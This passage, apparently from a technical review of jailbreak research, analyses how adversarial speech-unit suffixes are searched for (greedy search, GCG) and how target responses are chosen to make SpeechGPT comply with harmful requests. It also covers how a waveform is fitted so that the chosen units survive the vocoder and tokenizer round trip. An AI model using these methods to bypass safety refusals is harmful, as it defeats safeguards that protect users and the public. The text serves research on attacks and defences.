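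The attacker could test changes to two positions at once, but a 200-unit suffix has 19,900 pairs of positions and each unit has 999 alternatives, which makes about 20 billion double replacements. Restarting from another random suffix takes much less computation. In the example, any starting suffix whose second unit is 1 leads to (4, 1) in one step.

Another way out is to replace the unit even when every candidate is worse than the current one. From (3, 4), the best change to the first position is unit 4, which raises the loss to 2.3. The next step changes the second unit to 1 and lowers the loss to 0.4. The description by Ma and colleagues would permit this, since they choose the best candidate without saying that it must beat the current unit. Because the loss can then rise, the attacker has to keep the best suffix found so far, as Krishnan and colleagues do in their search over text suffixes.

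### What access the search needs

The attacker in this search is called "white-box" but sees only loss values, so "grey-box" would be a better description. The search also doesn't match Ma and colleagues' threat model, in which the attacker submits audio and observes the loss. In the search, the attacker replaces units directly, without passing each candidate through the vocoder and the tokenizer, and therefore needs access to the units.

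### Using gradients to choose candidates

An attacker who has the model's weights can use gradients to choose candidates. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG) to find suffixes made of text tokens. The same procedure can be applied to SpeechGPT because its speech units and text tokens share one embedding matrix. The attacker only has to limit the candidates to the rows for speech units.

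GCG starts by computing g_i, the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i. Replacing unit c with unit v moves the embedding from E_c to E_v, and the gradient gives an estimate of the effect:

ΔL ≈ g_i · (E_v − E_c)

One backward pass gives g_i for every position. Multiplying these by the embedding matrix then gives an estimate for each of the n × K possible replacements without running the model again.

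Suppose the embeddings in the toy example have two dimensions. At the first position of the starting sequence, (2, 3), unit 2 has the embedding (0.2, 0.1) and the gradient is (0.5, −1.0).

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (1.0, 0.3) | +0.20 | −0.4 |
| Unit 3 | (−0.4, 0.9) | −1.10 | −0.9 |
| Unit 4 | (0.1, −0.6) | +0.65 | −0.3 |

The estimate correctly ranks unit 3 as the best choice but has the wrong sign for the other two. Such errors are expected because a gradient describes very small changes, and swapping one unit for another is a jump. GCG therefore uses the estimates only to make a shortlist, then computes the true losses to choose from it. Each step goes as follows.

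1. Compute the gradient at every suffix position.
2. At each position, keep the k tokens with the best estimates.
3. Draw B single replacements at random from these n × k candidates.
4. Run the model on each of the B altered suffixes, and keep the one with the lowest loss.

The next step computes new gradients, because changing one unit alters the effect of changing the others.

| | Greedy search with losses only | GCG |
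|---|---|---|
| Can submit units to the model | required | required |
| Loss for the target response | required | required |
| Weights and gradients | not required | required |
| Source of candidates | random draws from the codebook | best gradient estimates at each position |
| Cost of a round | n × k runs per sweep | one gradient computation and B runs per step |
| Units changed in a round | up to n | one |

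Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, an earlier method that also uses gradients to choose candidates. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG tests candidates from all positions and keeps the one with the lowest loss. With the same number of candidates per step, GCG got the model to reproduce the exact target string in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%. Two other gradient-based methods, PEZ and GBDA, never produced an exact match.

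Ma and colleagues also fix the position before comparing candidates, so their search may waste effort in the same way. But the evidence for this waste comes from a comparison that used text tokens and gradient shortlists, so it is only suggestive for their search, which uses neither.

GCG can stall too. It changes one token per step, so it can also get stuck at (3, 4), although it may escape because it accepts the best of its B candidates even if none improves the loss. It may also miss a useful replacement if a wrong estimate keeps that token off the shortlist. When Krishnan and colleagues ran GCG on text suffixes for 1,000 steps, the loss fell mostly in the first few hundred. A flat curve after that could mean either that the suffix was already good or that the search had stopped finding better ones.

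Kang and colleagues don't name the algorithm that picks the units in AdvWave's first phase, though they cite the GCG paper for the idea of a suffix. They allow at most 3,000 epochs and stop early when the loss falls below 0.1, but they don't say whether these limits apply to the units, the waveform or both. If the loss is an average over target tokens, as is usual, a loss of 0.1 on a ten-token opening means the whole opening has a probability of about 37%. A sampled reply would not begin with it more often than not, although a model that always picks the most likely token would probably reproduce it.

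An attacker can avoid the search over units by running GCG on the underlying text model and having a speech synthesiser read the suffix aloud. Kang and colleagues tried this with suffixes found on Llama 2, but it worked far less often on SpeechGPT than AdvWave did. GCG had chosen those suffixes for their effect as text tokens, and once spoken they reached SpeechGPT as speech units that no search had tested.

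### How much searching 200 units took

Ma and colleagues report how many iterations their search needed with a suffix of 200 adversarial units. This suffix adds at least four seconds of audio after the spoken request. They compared the suffix search with a version that has no spoken request and can change every unit.

| Category of request | Iterations, spoken request kept | Iterations, every unit free |
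|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 376.5 | 239.1 |
| Hate speech | 313.7 | 287.8 |
| Physical harm | 389.1 | 264.0 |
| Fraud | 348.1 | 277.6 |
| Pornography | 330.9 | 212.2 |
| Privacy violation | 419.6 | 291.1 |
| Average | 363.0 | 262.0 |

The free search needed fewer iterations in all six categories and 28% fewer on average. Ma and colleagues say this is because it doesn't have to consider audio quality. This is hard to reconcile with their algorithm, in which the loss depends only on the target response in both versions. A more likely reason is that when the spoken request stays in the input, the suffix has to overcome any tendency the model has to refuse it, while an input with every unit free contains no intelligible request to refuse.

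It is unclear what counts as one iteration. According to the paper, the search samples candidates "at each step, for every token position". If taken literally, this means each iteration covers every position, so 363 iterations on a 200-unit suffix would involve about 72,600 position updates. With ten candidates per position, that would require 726,000 model runs for a single question.

An iteration could also mean one position update. In that case, 363 iterations would update each position less than twice, and with ten candidates the search would take 3,630 runs. The number of runs differs by a factor of 200 between the two readings. Ma and colleagues don't define the term in the paper or in their conference slides. The wording fits the full sweep better, but the public code is worth checking before comparing the number of runs with that of another attack.

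Krishnan and colleagues used 1,000 GCG steps with 32 candidates each and scored every candidate on eight requests, for a total of 256,000 request-level evaluations. This total is between the low and high estimates for Ma and colleagues. But Krishnan and colleagues ran the search once to get a suffix for use on many requests, while Ma and colleagues optimised a new suffix for each question.

Zou and colleagues describe how to find such a shared suffix. The search begins with one request. Once the suffix works on it, the search adds a second request and minimises the sum of the two losses, then adds more requests in the same way. This procedure does not depend on the tokens being text, so an attacker could also use it for units. Testing each candidate would take one model run per request.

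The averages are also hard to interpret because some attacks failed, and the paper doesn't specify a search limit or how failures were counted. Including failed searches at the limit where they stopped would raise the average, while excluding them would lower it. According to the slides, 300 to 400 units are enough to jailbreak the model on almost all the harmful prompts, so the main success figures may come from longer suffixes than the iteration counts do.

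### Choosing the target response

The search only lowers the loss for the text that the attacker has specified, so even a good search can fail if the target is poorly chosen. Zou and colleagues specified only the opening of the answer, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A complete answer would be a harder target because the model could comply in many other wordings to which it assigns a higher probability. It would also make the suffix specific to a single request.

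A very short target has the opposite problem. Suppose a user asks for a poem about rain and the attacker's target is only "Sure". A suffix that amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke" would make "Sure" more likely, but the model would then tell a joke. Restating the request in the target prevents this, because the model has to begin its response by introducing the poem. This matters even more when the attacker is free to choose every unit, because the input then contains no request and the topic can appear only in the target.

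The opening also has to suit the model. Kang and colleagues observed that SpeechGPT often transcribes the spoken question before it answers, whereas Qwen2-Audio tends to answer directly. If a model almost always begins with a transcription, "Sure" might have a probability of only 0.001 as the first token. It would then add 6.9 to the summed loss, or 1.4 to the average for a five-token target, even if the other four tokens were certain. The search would have to make the model change the format of its reply as well as comply.

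Kang and colleagues adapt the target to the model and the request in four steps.

1. GPT-4o rewrites the harmful request as a harmless one with the same structure. For example, a question about making a weapon becomes a question about making a cake.
2. A speech synthesiser reads the harmless version aloud.
3. The target model answers it.
4. GPT-4o studies how the model opens its answers and writes a similar opening for the original request.

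The model will answer the harmless version, so the attacker learns what a willing reply looks like without having to break the refusal first.

Kang and colleagues compared these adaptive targets with the fixed target "Sure!" on SpeechGPT, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni. The adaptive targets led to more successful attacks on all three models, though the comparison appears only in a chart without printed values. Only SpeechGPT has units to search, so the results for the other two models come from optimising the waveform.

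The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of matching the model's style. The fixed target, "Sure!", is extremely short and doesn't mention the request. Zou and colleagues' argument implies that such a target would do badly even against a model that opens every reply with "Sure". The appendix of *AdvWave* prints three adaptive targets for SpeechGPT, two of which begin with "Sure" and none with a transcription of the request. In these examples at least, the adaptive targets differ from the fixed one mainly in being longer and, in two of the three cases, in naming the task. A stronger baseline would have been Zou and colleagues' fixed template, which restates the request but isn't adapted to the model's usual replies.

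Each extra word in the target helps keep the reply on topic, but it also gives the search another token to make likely. Ma and colleagues attribute many of their failed attacks to overly long and specific targets, and to the length of the suffix.

### Units in models other than SpeechGPT

The attack by Ma and colleagues and the first phase of AdvWave both search over the speech units of SpeechGPT, a 2023 model. Some recent optimisation attacks avoid the problem by targeting models in which gradients can flow back to the audio. Krishnan and colleagues chose their four models partly for this reason.

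Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, likewise attack Qwen2-Audio, a continuous-feature model. They optimise two or four seconds of noise to make the model output an exact phrase, such as its own wake-up call. Their loss is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so it is minimised at the same point as L. They differentiate it back to the waveform and run 5,000 gradient steps, without searching a list of units. Such results show that target-response optimisation works on newer models, but not how hard a unit search on a newer model would be.

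The number of model runs in such a search would depend on the tokenizer. A four-second suffix has 200 positions with SpeechGPT's units and 50 with GLM-4-Voice's 80-millisecond units, so a sweep with the same k takes a quarter as many runs on GLM-4-Voice. If a language model reads all eight of Mimi's tokens for each frame, the suffix has 400 positions, and a sweep takes twice as many runs as on SpeechGPT.

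## Why a unit sequence may not survive conversion to sound and back

A unit search produces a sequence of unit indices, u. An attacker who can submit only audio cannot enter u directly, but can convert it to sound with a unit vocoder, V. The model's tokenizer, T, then converts the sound back to units, so the language model receives T(V(u)), which often differs from u. Wu, Milis and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Distortion-Free Watermark for Autoregressive Audio Generation Models*, call this difference "retokenization mismatch".

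Most measurements of how well units survive being converted to sound and tokenized again come from research on audio compression and watermarking, where the same problem arises. Some speech watermarks are statistical patterns in the units that a model generates, and a detector has to recover those units from the audio to find the pattern.

The vocoder's output is only one of the waveforms the attacker could play. Yi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LILAC*, define the set of all waveforms that an encoder maps to a given token sequence. With the tokenizer T in place of their encoder, the set is

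F(u) = {w : T(w) = u}

A sequence u is realisable if F(u) contains at least one waveform. When V(u) is not in F(u), the attacker can try to repair the mismatches by optimising the waveform, but this cannot recover u exactly if F(u) is empty.

An attack can succeed without recovering u exactly, as long as the recovered units make the target response likely. But the search measured the loss only of u and perhaps of a few similar sequences, so the attacker doesn't know the loss of the recovered sequence. In the previous section's toy search, the best suffix, (4, 1), had a loss of 0.4, and replacing either unit raises the loss to at least 2.3.

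### Good sound does not guarantee the right units

The tokenizer may not recover the same units from the converted audio, even if the audio is intelligible (a listener can make out the words) or natural (it sounds like a person speaking). An adversarial suffix needs the right units and usually contains no words. Intelligibility matters for the spoken request before the suffix, and naturalness matters mainly if the attacker wants to avoid attention.

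Yi and colleagues passed 100 clips of read English through five neural codecs and measured all three properties. The table gives the results after one round trip. The word error rates come from a speech recogniser, and the naturalness score is an automatic estimate of how listeners would rate the clip on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Codec | Bits per second | Tokens recovered | Word error rate | Naturalness |
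|---|---|---|---|---|
| LILAC, low-quality test version | 750 | 100% | 46.8% | 1.3 |
| EnCodec | 1,500 | 80.5% | 11.5% | 1.6 |
| Mimi | 1,100 | 32.9% | 9.9% | 3.7 |
| FocalCodec | 650 | 10.9% | 7.2% | 4.1 |
| DAC | 24,000 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 4.1 |

Re-encoding DAC's audio recovers almost none of the original tokens, even though the audio sounds about as natural as the original recordings. With the test version of LILAC, re-encoding recovers every token despite nearly half the words being garbled.

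In the table, token recovery falls as naturalness rises, but this does not always hold. The finished version of LILAC scores 4.1 for naturalness and still recovers every token. Yi and colleagues also advise against comparing the codecs with one another, because their bit rates are very different. At this setting, DAC uses 320 bits per frame and EnCodec uses 20, so DAC has far more tokens to recover, and many of them encode tiny details.

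### Counting the errors

The simplest measure of a round trip compares the intended and recovered sequences position by position. Suppose the attacker wants the units 12, 7, 31, 5, 18, 44, 9, 26 and the tokenizer inserts one extra unit, 60, after the second position.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 12 | 7 | 31 | 5 | 18 | 44 | 9 | 26 | |
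| Recovered | 12 | 7 | 60 | 31 | 5 | 18 | 44 | 9 | 26 |

Only two of the eight positions match, so the match rate is 25%, even though all eight intended units are present in the right order. Dropping the 31 instead would also leave two matches.

Unit edit distance avoids this problem. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Here the distance is 1 in both cases, and dividing it by the length of the intended sequence gives a unit error rate of 12.5%.

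Codecs keep a fixed number of frames, so position-by-position matching works reasonably well for them. In a tokenizer that merges repeats, a single wrong frame can change the length of the sequence. If the frames 5, 5, 5, 5 come back as 5, 5, 9, 5, the merged sequence is 5, 9, 5 instead of 5, so it has two extra units. If 5, 5, 8, 3 comes back as 5, 5, 5, 3, the merged sequence is 5, 3 instead of 5, 8, 3.

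Neither measure shows whether the attack still works. An extra unit near the start may hardly affect the loss, or it may stop the suffix from working. The attacker has to run the recovered sequence through the model to find out.

### What resynthesis of ordinary speech shows

Researchers were turning HuBERT units back into speech several years before anyone attacked SpeechGPT. In *Textless Speech-to-Speech Translation on Real Data* (2021), Lee, Gong and colleagues built a system that translates speech through units alone. To check the vocoder, they converted recordings to units, resynthesised the speech and ran a speech recogniser on it. On English recordings from LJ Speech, the word error rate was 2.0% for the original audio, 2.8% after resynthesis from units and 3.4% after resynthesis from merged units.

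The tokenizer matches the description of SpeechGPT's and is probably the same one. But the conditions were favourable, because the vocoder had been trained on about 22 hours of speech from the same speaker. On VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches by many speakers, the error rate rose from 14.2% for the original audio to 22.4% for merged units.

Even the good result is weak evidence that an adversarial sequence would survive. Word error rate measures whether the words survive, and a recogniser can often identify a word even when several of its units have changed. Word error rate is also undefined for a suffix that contains no words.

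The test sequences were also unusually easy to convert because they all came from recordings, so each was already known to be producible from audio. A suffix found by search may not be producible from any audio. The search by Ma and colleagues starts from random units and scores them only by their effect on the model's response, so it does not favour sequences that occur in speech.

The vocoder's training makes this difference worse. Lee and colleagues trained their vocoder on units from real recordings to produce convincing speech and predict how long each unit lasts. The training objective does not measure whether the output tokenizes back to the same units. When the units come from a recording, speech that imitates the recording well also tends to tokenize back to them. A sequence found by search does not come from a recording, so the vocoder has to extrapolate.

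Some evidence suggests that the origin of a sequence matters. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) tests the tokenizer in Moshi, a spoken-dialogue model, and reports that sequences generated by a model behave differently from those encoded from existing recordings. Generated speech at least resembles the training data, but a suffix that began as random units may not.

### Units depend on the surrounding sound

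An attacker cannot easily fix a bad round trip one unit at a time, because changing the sound in one frame can also change the units of its neighbours.

Consider a toy tokenizer that measures loudness from 0 to 1 and averages each frame with the frames on either side. It assigns the unit L if the average is below 0.2, H if it is above 0.8, and M otherwise. Five frames with a loudness of 0.1 in a longer quiet passage give L, L, L, L, L. Raising only the middle frame to 0.7 lifts three of the averages to 0.3, so the units become L, M, M, M, L.

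HuBERT's transformer can combine information from the whole recording, so a change in one place can alter the units for untouched sound much further away. *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured how surrounding sound affects codec tokens by encoding whole recordings, then cutting out 0.2-second slices and encoding those alone. EnCodec assigned the same tokens to a slice 47% of the time with six codebooks, DAC 39% and SpeechTokenizer 15%. Counting only the first three codebooks raised the figures for EnCodec and SpeechTokenizer to 61% and 27%.

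The figures don't carry over directly to SpeechGPT, because every frame in such a short slice is near an edge and codecs encode finer detail than k-means units do. But if an attacker synthesises a suffix, checks its units and then joins it to a spoken request, SpeechGPT's units can still change on both sides of the join, so the attacker has to test the complete recording.

Timing causes a related problem. With HuBERT's 320-sample frames, a suffix that follows a request of 32,100 samples starts 100 samples into a frame, so every frame in it covers a slightly different stretch of sound than when the suffix stands alone. In *Code Drift* (O'Reilly, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), shifting the audio by up to 2 milliseconds, a tenth of a HuBERT frame, was enough to change codec tokens. Codecs whose tokens were more sensitive to these shifts tended to preserve sound quality better over repeated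 encoding. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that preserving quality depends on encoding fine timing.

Some quantisers add context of their own. Visser and Kamper (2025), in *Spoken Language Modeling with Duration-Penalized Self-Supervised Units*, choose the units of a whole recording together by minimising

Σ_t ( ||x_t − c_{u_t}||² − λ · [u_t = u_{t−1}] )

The bracket equals 1 if a frame has the same unit as the frame before it and 0 otherwise, so λ rewards longer runs. In the three-centroid toy codebook, nearest-centroid assignment gave 1, 1, 2, 3. With λ = 2, the best sequence is 1, 1, 1, 3, because the reward outweighs the third frame's extra distance to c₁. An attacker who wanted that frame to receive unit 2 would have to consider its neighbours as well as its nearest centroid.

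### Durations, voice and pitch

With merged units, the vocoder relies on a duration predictor. Lee and colleagues found that the predictor's errors had little effect on ordinary speech. Merging raised the word error rate by 0.6 percentage points in English and 2.0 in French, beyond the loss from resynthesis itself, and left it practically unchanged in Spanish.

SpeechGPT's tokenizer merges repeated units when it converts the audio back, so a unit that lasts four frames instead of three does no harm if all four frames tokenize correctly. But the wrong duration can change which units the tokenizer produces. A unit that lasts only one frame may blend into its neighbours and disappear, and a long one may turn into a different unit partway through. The duration predictor learned from natural sequences, so it may predict durations poorly for units that rarely occur together.

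The attacker also has to choose a voice, and sometimes a pitch, for the vocoder. The choice of voice matters because the units depend heavily on the speaker as well as the words. Lee and colleagues compared the merged units from 400 pairs of English recordings in which two people read the same text, and found a unit error rate of 74.4%.

This is hard to reconcile with *Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation With Discrete Units* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which describes such units as able to separate linguistic content from speaker identity and prosody. But the recordings also differed in accent, background noise and silences, so not all of the 74.4% is due to the voice. The earlier system also used only 100 clusters, and a larger codebook can capture more of these differences.

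An attacker can therefore get different units back by changing only the vocoder's voice. The attacker can easily retry by synthesising the same suffix in several voices and keeping the version with the lowest loss. An attacker who instead chooses a voice to suit the listener, such as the voice from the spoken request, may lose some of the intended units.

### Sequences that no sound produces

Context dependence can also make a sequence unrealisable. In the toy loudness tokenizer, L can never come directly before H. A frame is L only if its loudness and that of its two neighbours add up to less than 0.6, and H only if they add up to more than 2.4. The groups of three for two adjacent frames share two frames, so L followed by H would require the total loudness of those shared frames to be both below 0.6 and above 1.4.

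The sequence L, M, H is possible, because loudness values of 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 produce it in the middle three frames. A search that treats the units as independent choices does not rule out impossible sequences, so it may well return L, H, which no loudness values can produce.

The overlap between HuBERT frames probably makes many unit sequences impossible to produce from any recording, in addition to those that merging excludes. Nobody can find out how many by counting because, although possible recordings vastly outnumber unit sequences, enormous numbers of recordings may share the same units.

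An attacker usually can't prove that no waveform encodes to a particular token sequence. Even if 1,000 vocoder settings fail to produce the sequence, another waveform might work. LILAC is an exception because its decoder turns every valid token sequence into a waveform that encodes back to the same sequence. Its encoder applies a reversible transform and discards some of the resulting numbers. Its decoder fills in replacements for those numbers and reverses the transform, so encoding the waveform again discards the replacements and recovers the original tokens.

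### Round trips measured in 2025 and 2026

Wu and colleagues report the figures closest to SpeechGPT's situation. They had Spirit LM, which also uses HuBERT units, respond to prompts from six datasets, then converted the responses to audio and tokenized them again. Between 36% and 43% of the units differed from the originals, depending on the dataset.

At the lower error rate, a 200-unit suffix would lose about 72 units. If errors were independent, the chance of recovering all 200 would be 0.64²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁹. Even a tokenizer that recovered 99% of units would return the suffix intact only 13% of the time. Real errors are not independent, but they would have to cluster extremely tightly for the full suffix to be likely to survive.

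A pattern that depends on several consecutive units is also fragile. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (Milis, Qin and colleagues, 2026) derives that if each unit survives with probability r and the watermark rule for one unit depends on the h units before it, the watermark's expected strength is proportional to r^(h+1). Similarly, if r is 0.64, an adversarial effect that relied on five particular consecutive units would survive with probability 0.64⁵, or about 11%. The search does not show how many consecutive units a suffix relies on.

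The errors do follow a pattern, though. Milis and colleagues encoded, decoded and re-encoded a collection of recordings and counted how often each token turned into each of the others. Most confusions were within small groups of neighbours. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted Spirit LM's units into clusters and counted a unit as correct if it came back as any unit in the same cluster. The error rate fell to between 21% and 23%, partly because a unit is more likely to match a cluster by chance than to match a single unit.

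Watermark designers exploit this pattern. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (Lee, Jeong and Liu, 2026) maps which tokens tend to replace one another and builds a watermark that varies little between likely substitutes. The paper reports detection rates of 77.5% to 93.0% after eight passes through other codecs. An attacker has less freedom than a watermark designer because the language model's response to each unit is already fixed. If the model responds similarly to neighbouring units, many errors won't affect the attack. But the search may have chosen a unit precisely because its embedding differs from those of its neighbours.

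Codec measurements vary much more. Yi and colleagues tested 12 codec configurations on 50 clips of read speech. The share of tokens that survived one round trip ranged from 85% for BigCodec to 11% for FocalCodec. EnCodec recovered 84% of its tokens at 1,500 bits per second but only 65% at 3,000, which fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that deeper codebooks are less stable.

FocalCodec's encoder starts with WavLM, a self-supervised speech network like HuBERT. FocalCodec's low score suggests that starting from such features doesn't make tokens stable. But it uses 13 bits per frame, which allows 8,192 possible tokens compared with SpeechGPT's 1,000, so its regions are probably smaller and easier to leave by accident.

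### Repeated encoding

Audio can pass through a codec more than once before it reaches a model, for example when someone edits a clip with one tool and shares it through another. Yi and colleagues encoded and decoded the same 100 clips up to 100 times and compared each new token sequence with the first one and the one just before it.

| Codec | Same as first, after 1 pass | Same as first, after 100 | Same as previous, after 100 |
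|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 80.5% | 71.4% | 99.9% |
| Mimi | 32.9% | 6.5% | 99.0% |
| DAC | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| FocalCodec | 10.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

After enough passes of decoding and re-encoding, EnCodec and Mimi tokens hardly change, but for Mimi almost none of the stable tokens are the original ones. DAC and FocalCodec tokens keep changing. An attacker could use repeated passes to find a sequence that survives the round trip, though it would no longer be the one the search had selected.

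Sound quality after one pass does not predict quality after many. O'Reilly and colleagues used PESQ, an automatic measure of similarity to the original on which an identical clip scores about 4.6. One version of the DAC codec, for audio sampled at 24,000 times a second, scored 4.30 after one encoding and 1.28 after 25. Another version, for 44,100 samples a second, scored lower at first, at 3.97, but fell only to 3.17. A measurement of one version of a codec may be a poor guide to another.

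### The same problem in text

Optimised text suffixes have a milder form of this problem. A search over text tokens might choose "sun" followed by "ny". Together they spell "sunny", which the tokenizer may encode as a single token. The model then receives one token instead of the two that the search tested.

Wu and colleagues describe text tokenization as deterministic and reversible, and Milis and colleagues put the token match rate for text at about 1. This is accurate for ordinary text, where converting a string to tokens and back restores the string. Converting tokens to a string and back does not always restore the tokens, because several token sequences can spell the same string and the tokenizer produces only one of them.

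For text, an attacker can check whether a token sequence survives by converting it to a string and running the tokenizer on that string. The tokens "sun" and "ny" correspond only to the string "sunny", so if the tokenizer splits "sunny" differently, no text can produce that sequence. The check takes almost no time, so a search can apply it to every candidate and discard those that change.

Applying the same filter to speech would require running the vocoder and HuBERT for each candidate. At the error rates measured for Spirit LM, it would reject almost every long suffix, including those that a different waveform could produce. A more workable search would change the vocoder's input but compute the loss on the units HuBERT extracts from the resulting audio. Every sequence it scored would then be realisable, and the attacker would already have audio that produces it. The search would be slower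 and less predictable, since changing one unit in the vocoder's input could change several of the extracted units.

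## Fitting a waveform to a chosen unit sequence

When the vocoder's audio doesn't tokenize back to the intended units, an attacker can keep the units fixed and adjust the audio until it does. Two published attacks on SpeechGPT do this. Ma and colleagues synthesise the whole unit sequence and add noise to the result. AdvWave, by Kang and colleagues, leaves the recording of the spoken request unchanged and optimises a stretch of sound after it. Other attacks skip the separate search for units and optimise the input directly, replacing the quantiser with an approximation. Researchers applied this method first to images and later to audio.

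### Why this step has a gradient

A gradient from the target response back to the sound has to pass through the quantiser, whose derivative is zero. Once the attacker has chosen the units, though, the loss no longer needs to involve the language model. Each unit has a centroid, the codebook gives its coordinates, and the attacker can measure how far each frame's vector is from that centroid before quantisation. For a frame with vector z and intended centroid c, the simplest loss is the squared distance, and its gradient with respect to the waveform w is

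∂/∂w ||z − c||² = 2(z − c) · ∂z/∂w

The quantiser does not appear in this product. The first factor is zero only when the vector is exactly on the centroid, and the second is the encoder's derivative, which was already informative.

In the three-centroid toy codebook, frame 2 is at (2.3, 1.2) and receives unit 1. Suppose the attacker wants unit 2, whose centroid is (4, 1). The gradient with respect to the vector is 2 × (−1.7, 0.2) = (−3.4, 0.4). Subtracting a tenth of the gradient moves the vector to (2.64, 1.16), which is past the border at 2.5, so the tokenizer now assigns unit 2.

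A real attacker can change only the audio samples. Changing them to correct one frame also moves the vectors of neighbouring frames and can push one of those out of its cell. The optimisation therefore reduces the sum of the losses over all frames.

This step needs only SpeechGPT's public encoder and centroids, so the attacker can do all of it offline. Having a gradient doesn't guarantee success, because the optimisation can get stuck in a local minimum. When it fails, the attacker can't easily tell whether it got stuck or whether no waveform produces the chosen unit sequence.

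### Adding noise to the vocoder's output

Ma and colleagues fit the waveform in four steps.

1. A HiFi-GAN vocoder synthesises a clip from the complete unit sequence, which includes the units of the spoken request and the adversarial suffix.
2. The attacker adds a noise perturbation that covers the whole clip.
3. HuBERT and the k-means codebook convert the noisy clip back into units.
4. The attacker computes a loss between these units and the intended ones, updates the noise, and repeats steps 2 to 4 until the sequences match.

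The vocoder's output is a good starting point. In the round trips measured on Spirit LM, about 60% of the units came back correctly without repair, so the noise only has to correct the rest. An arbitrary waveform would start with nearly every frame in the wrong cell.

The paper describes the loss in step 4 as a comparison between the new unit sequence and the target sequence. A literal comparison would not give a gradient, so the optimisation presumably uses a continuous quantity, such as the distance from each vector to its intended centroid. Ma and colleagues have published code that can be used to check this.

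They say that the "global clustering of audio tokens" makes it necessary to add noise over the whole clip, and that this reduces fidelity. A more likely cause is that HuBERT's transformer mixes information between frames. The clustering itself is probably not the cause, since nearest-centroid assignment treats each frame separately.

Ma and colleagues also say that the optimisation preserves perceptual similarity because the units of the request stay the same, but recordings that sound quite different can share the same units. The vocoder in step 1 also resynthesises the request, so the final clip has the vocoder's voice instead of the original speaker's, with added noise.

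### How much noise it takes

Ma and colleagues varied the noise budget and measured the attack success rate and the reconstruction loss, which they call "reverse loss". The reconstruction loss fell sharply once the budget exceeded 0.04. The success rate rose with the budget and exceeded 93% at 0.1. At every budget, the attack succeeded more often when the clip contained the spoken request than when every unit was free.

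If the budget limits each sample on the usual scale, where the loudest possible sample is 1, then 0.04 is 28 decibels below the maximum and 0.1 is 20 decibels below. Speech rarely stays near the maximum, so noise that used the full 0.1 throughout could be about as loud as the speech. The actual noise may be much quieter, as TAGO's was on Qwen3-Omni with the same budget.

The noise budget limits how far each vector can move. Suppose three misplaced frames are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 from the borders of their intended cells. If the budget allows a vector to move by 0.2, the attacker can correct only the first. Doubling the budget might allow a move of 0.4, which would correct the second as well. The attacker must therefore trade cleaner sound for more correct units. Frames that the vocoder got badly wrong require the most noise.

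Ma and colleagues suggest that a larger budget lets the model give jailbreak responses with higher confidence. Better unit recovery would explain this, but the experiment reports a loss rather than a unit match rate, so it doesn't show how many of the intended units the model received at each budget. It also has no control with unoptimised noise of equal loudness, so some of the rise in success could come from the noise itself. This control matters for SpeechGPT because simple edits to the recording often jailbroke it in *JALMBench*.

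At small budgets, clips with a spoken request had a slightly higher reconstruction loss than clips without one. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the structure of speech, which is a little surprising because a vocoder trained on speech should reproduce the units of a spoken request better than those of a random-looking suffix. A simpler explanation is that the clips with a request may be longer. If the loss is a sum over frames, a longer clip has a higher loss even when each frame matches equally well.

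### AdvWave's loss for each frame

AdvWave's second phase states its loss explicitly. For a clip with feature vectors x_j and intended units I_j, Kang and colleagues minimise

L_align = Σ_j max( ||x_j − c_{I_j}||² − max_{i ≠ I_j} ||x_j − c_i||² + α, 0 )

This is a triplet loss, which compares a point with one it should be close to and one it should be far from. The first term is the squared distance to the intended centroid, the second is the squared distance to a wrong centroid, and α is a margin, set to 1. A frame adds nothing to the loss once its first term is smaller than its second by at least α.

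As printed, the formula's inner "max" selects the farthest wrong centroid, but the tokenizer assigns the nearest centroid, so the comparison should be with the nearest wrong one. For example, suppose the centroids are on a line at 0, 1 and 10 and the attacker wants the unit at 0.

| Feature | Centroid the tokenizer picks | Loss as printed | Loss with nearest wrong centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 12 | 21 |
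| 4 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a feature at 0.9, the printed loss is 0.81 − 82.81 + 1 = −81, which the outer "max" raises to 0. The optimisation would therefore not change this frame, even though the tokenizer assigns it the wrong unit. If the loss used the nearest wrong centroid instead, it would be 0.81 − 0.01 + 1 = 1.8, and its gradient would push the feature towards 0.

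The problem would be worse with SpeechGPT's codebook. A frame would have a positive loss only if the intended centroid were the farthest of all 1,000, or within the margin of the farthest. Almost any sound would have zero loss from the start, so there would be almost no loss for the second phase to reduce.

The same formula appears in both the December 2024 preprint by Kang and colleagues, where it is called a "retention loss", and the conference version, but it is probably a misprint. The accompanying text says that each vector should be close to its intended centroid and away from the others, which describes the version with the nearest wrong centroid. Kang and colleagues also found that the triplet loss worked much better than a mean-square loss, which is hard to believe if the triplet loss was almost always zero, as the printed formula implies. The paper has a similar slip where it refers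 readers to the unit-matching objective for models without a quantiser, which have no units to match. AdvWave's code does not appear to be public, so readers cannot check which version Kang and colleagues ran.

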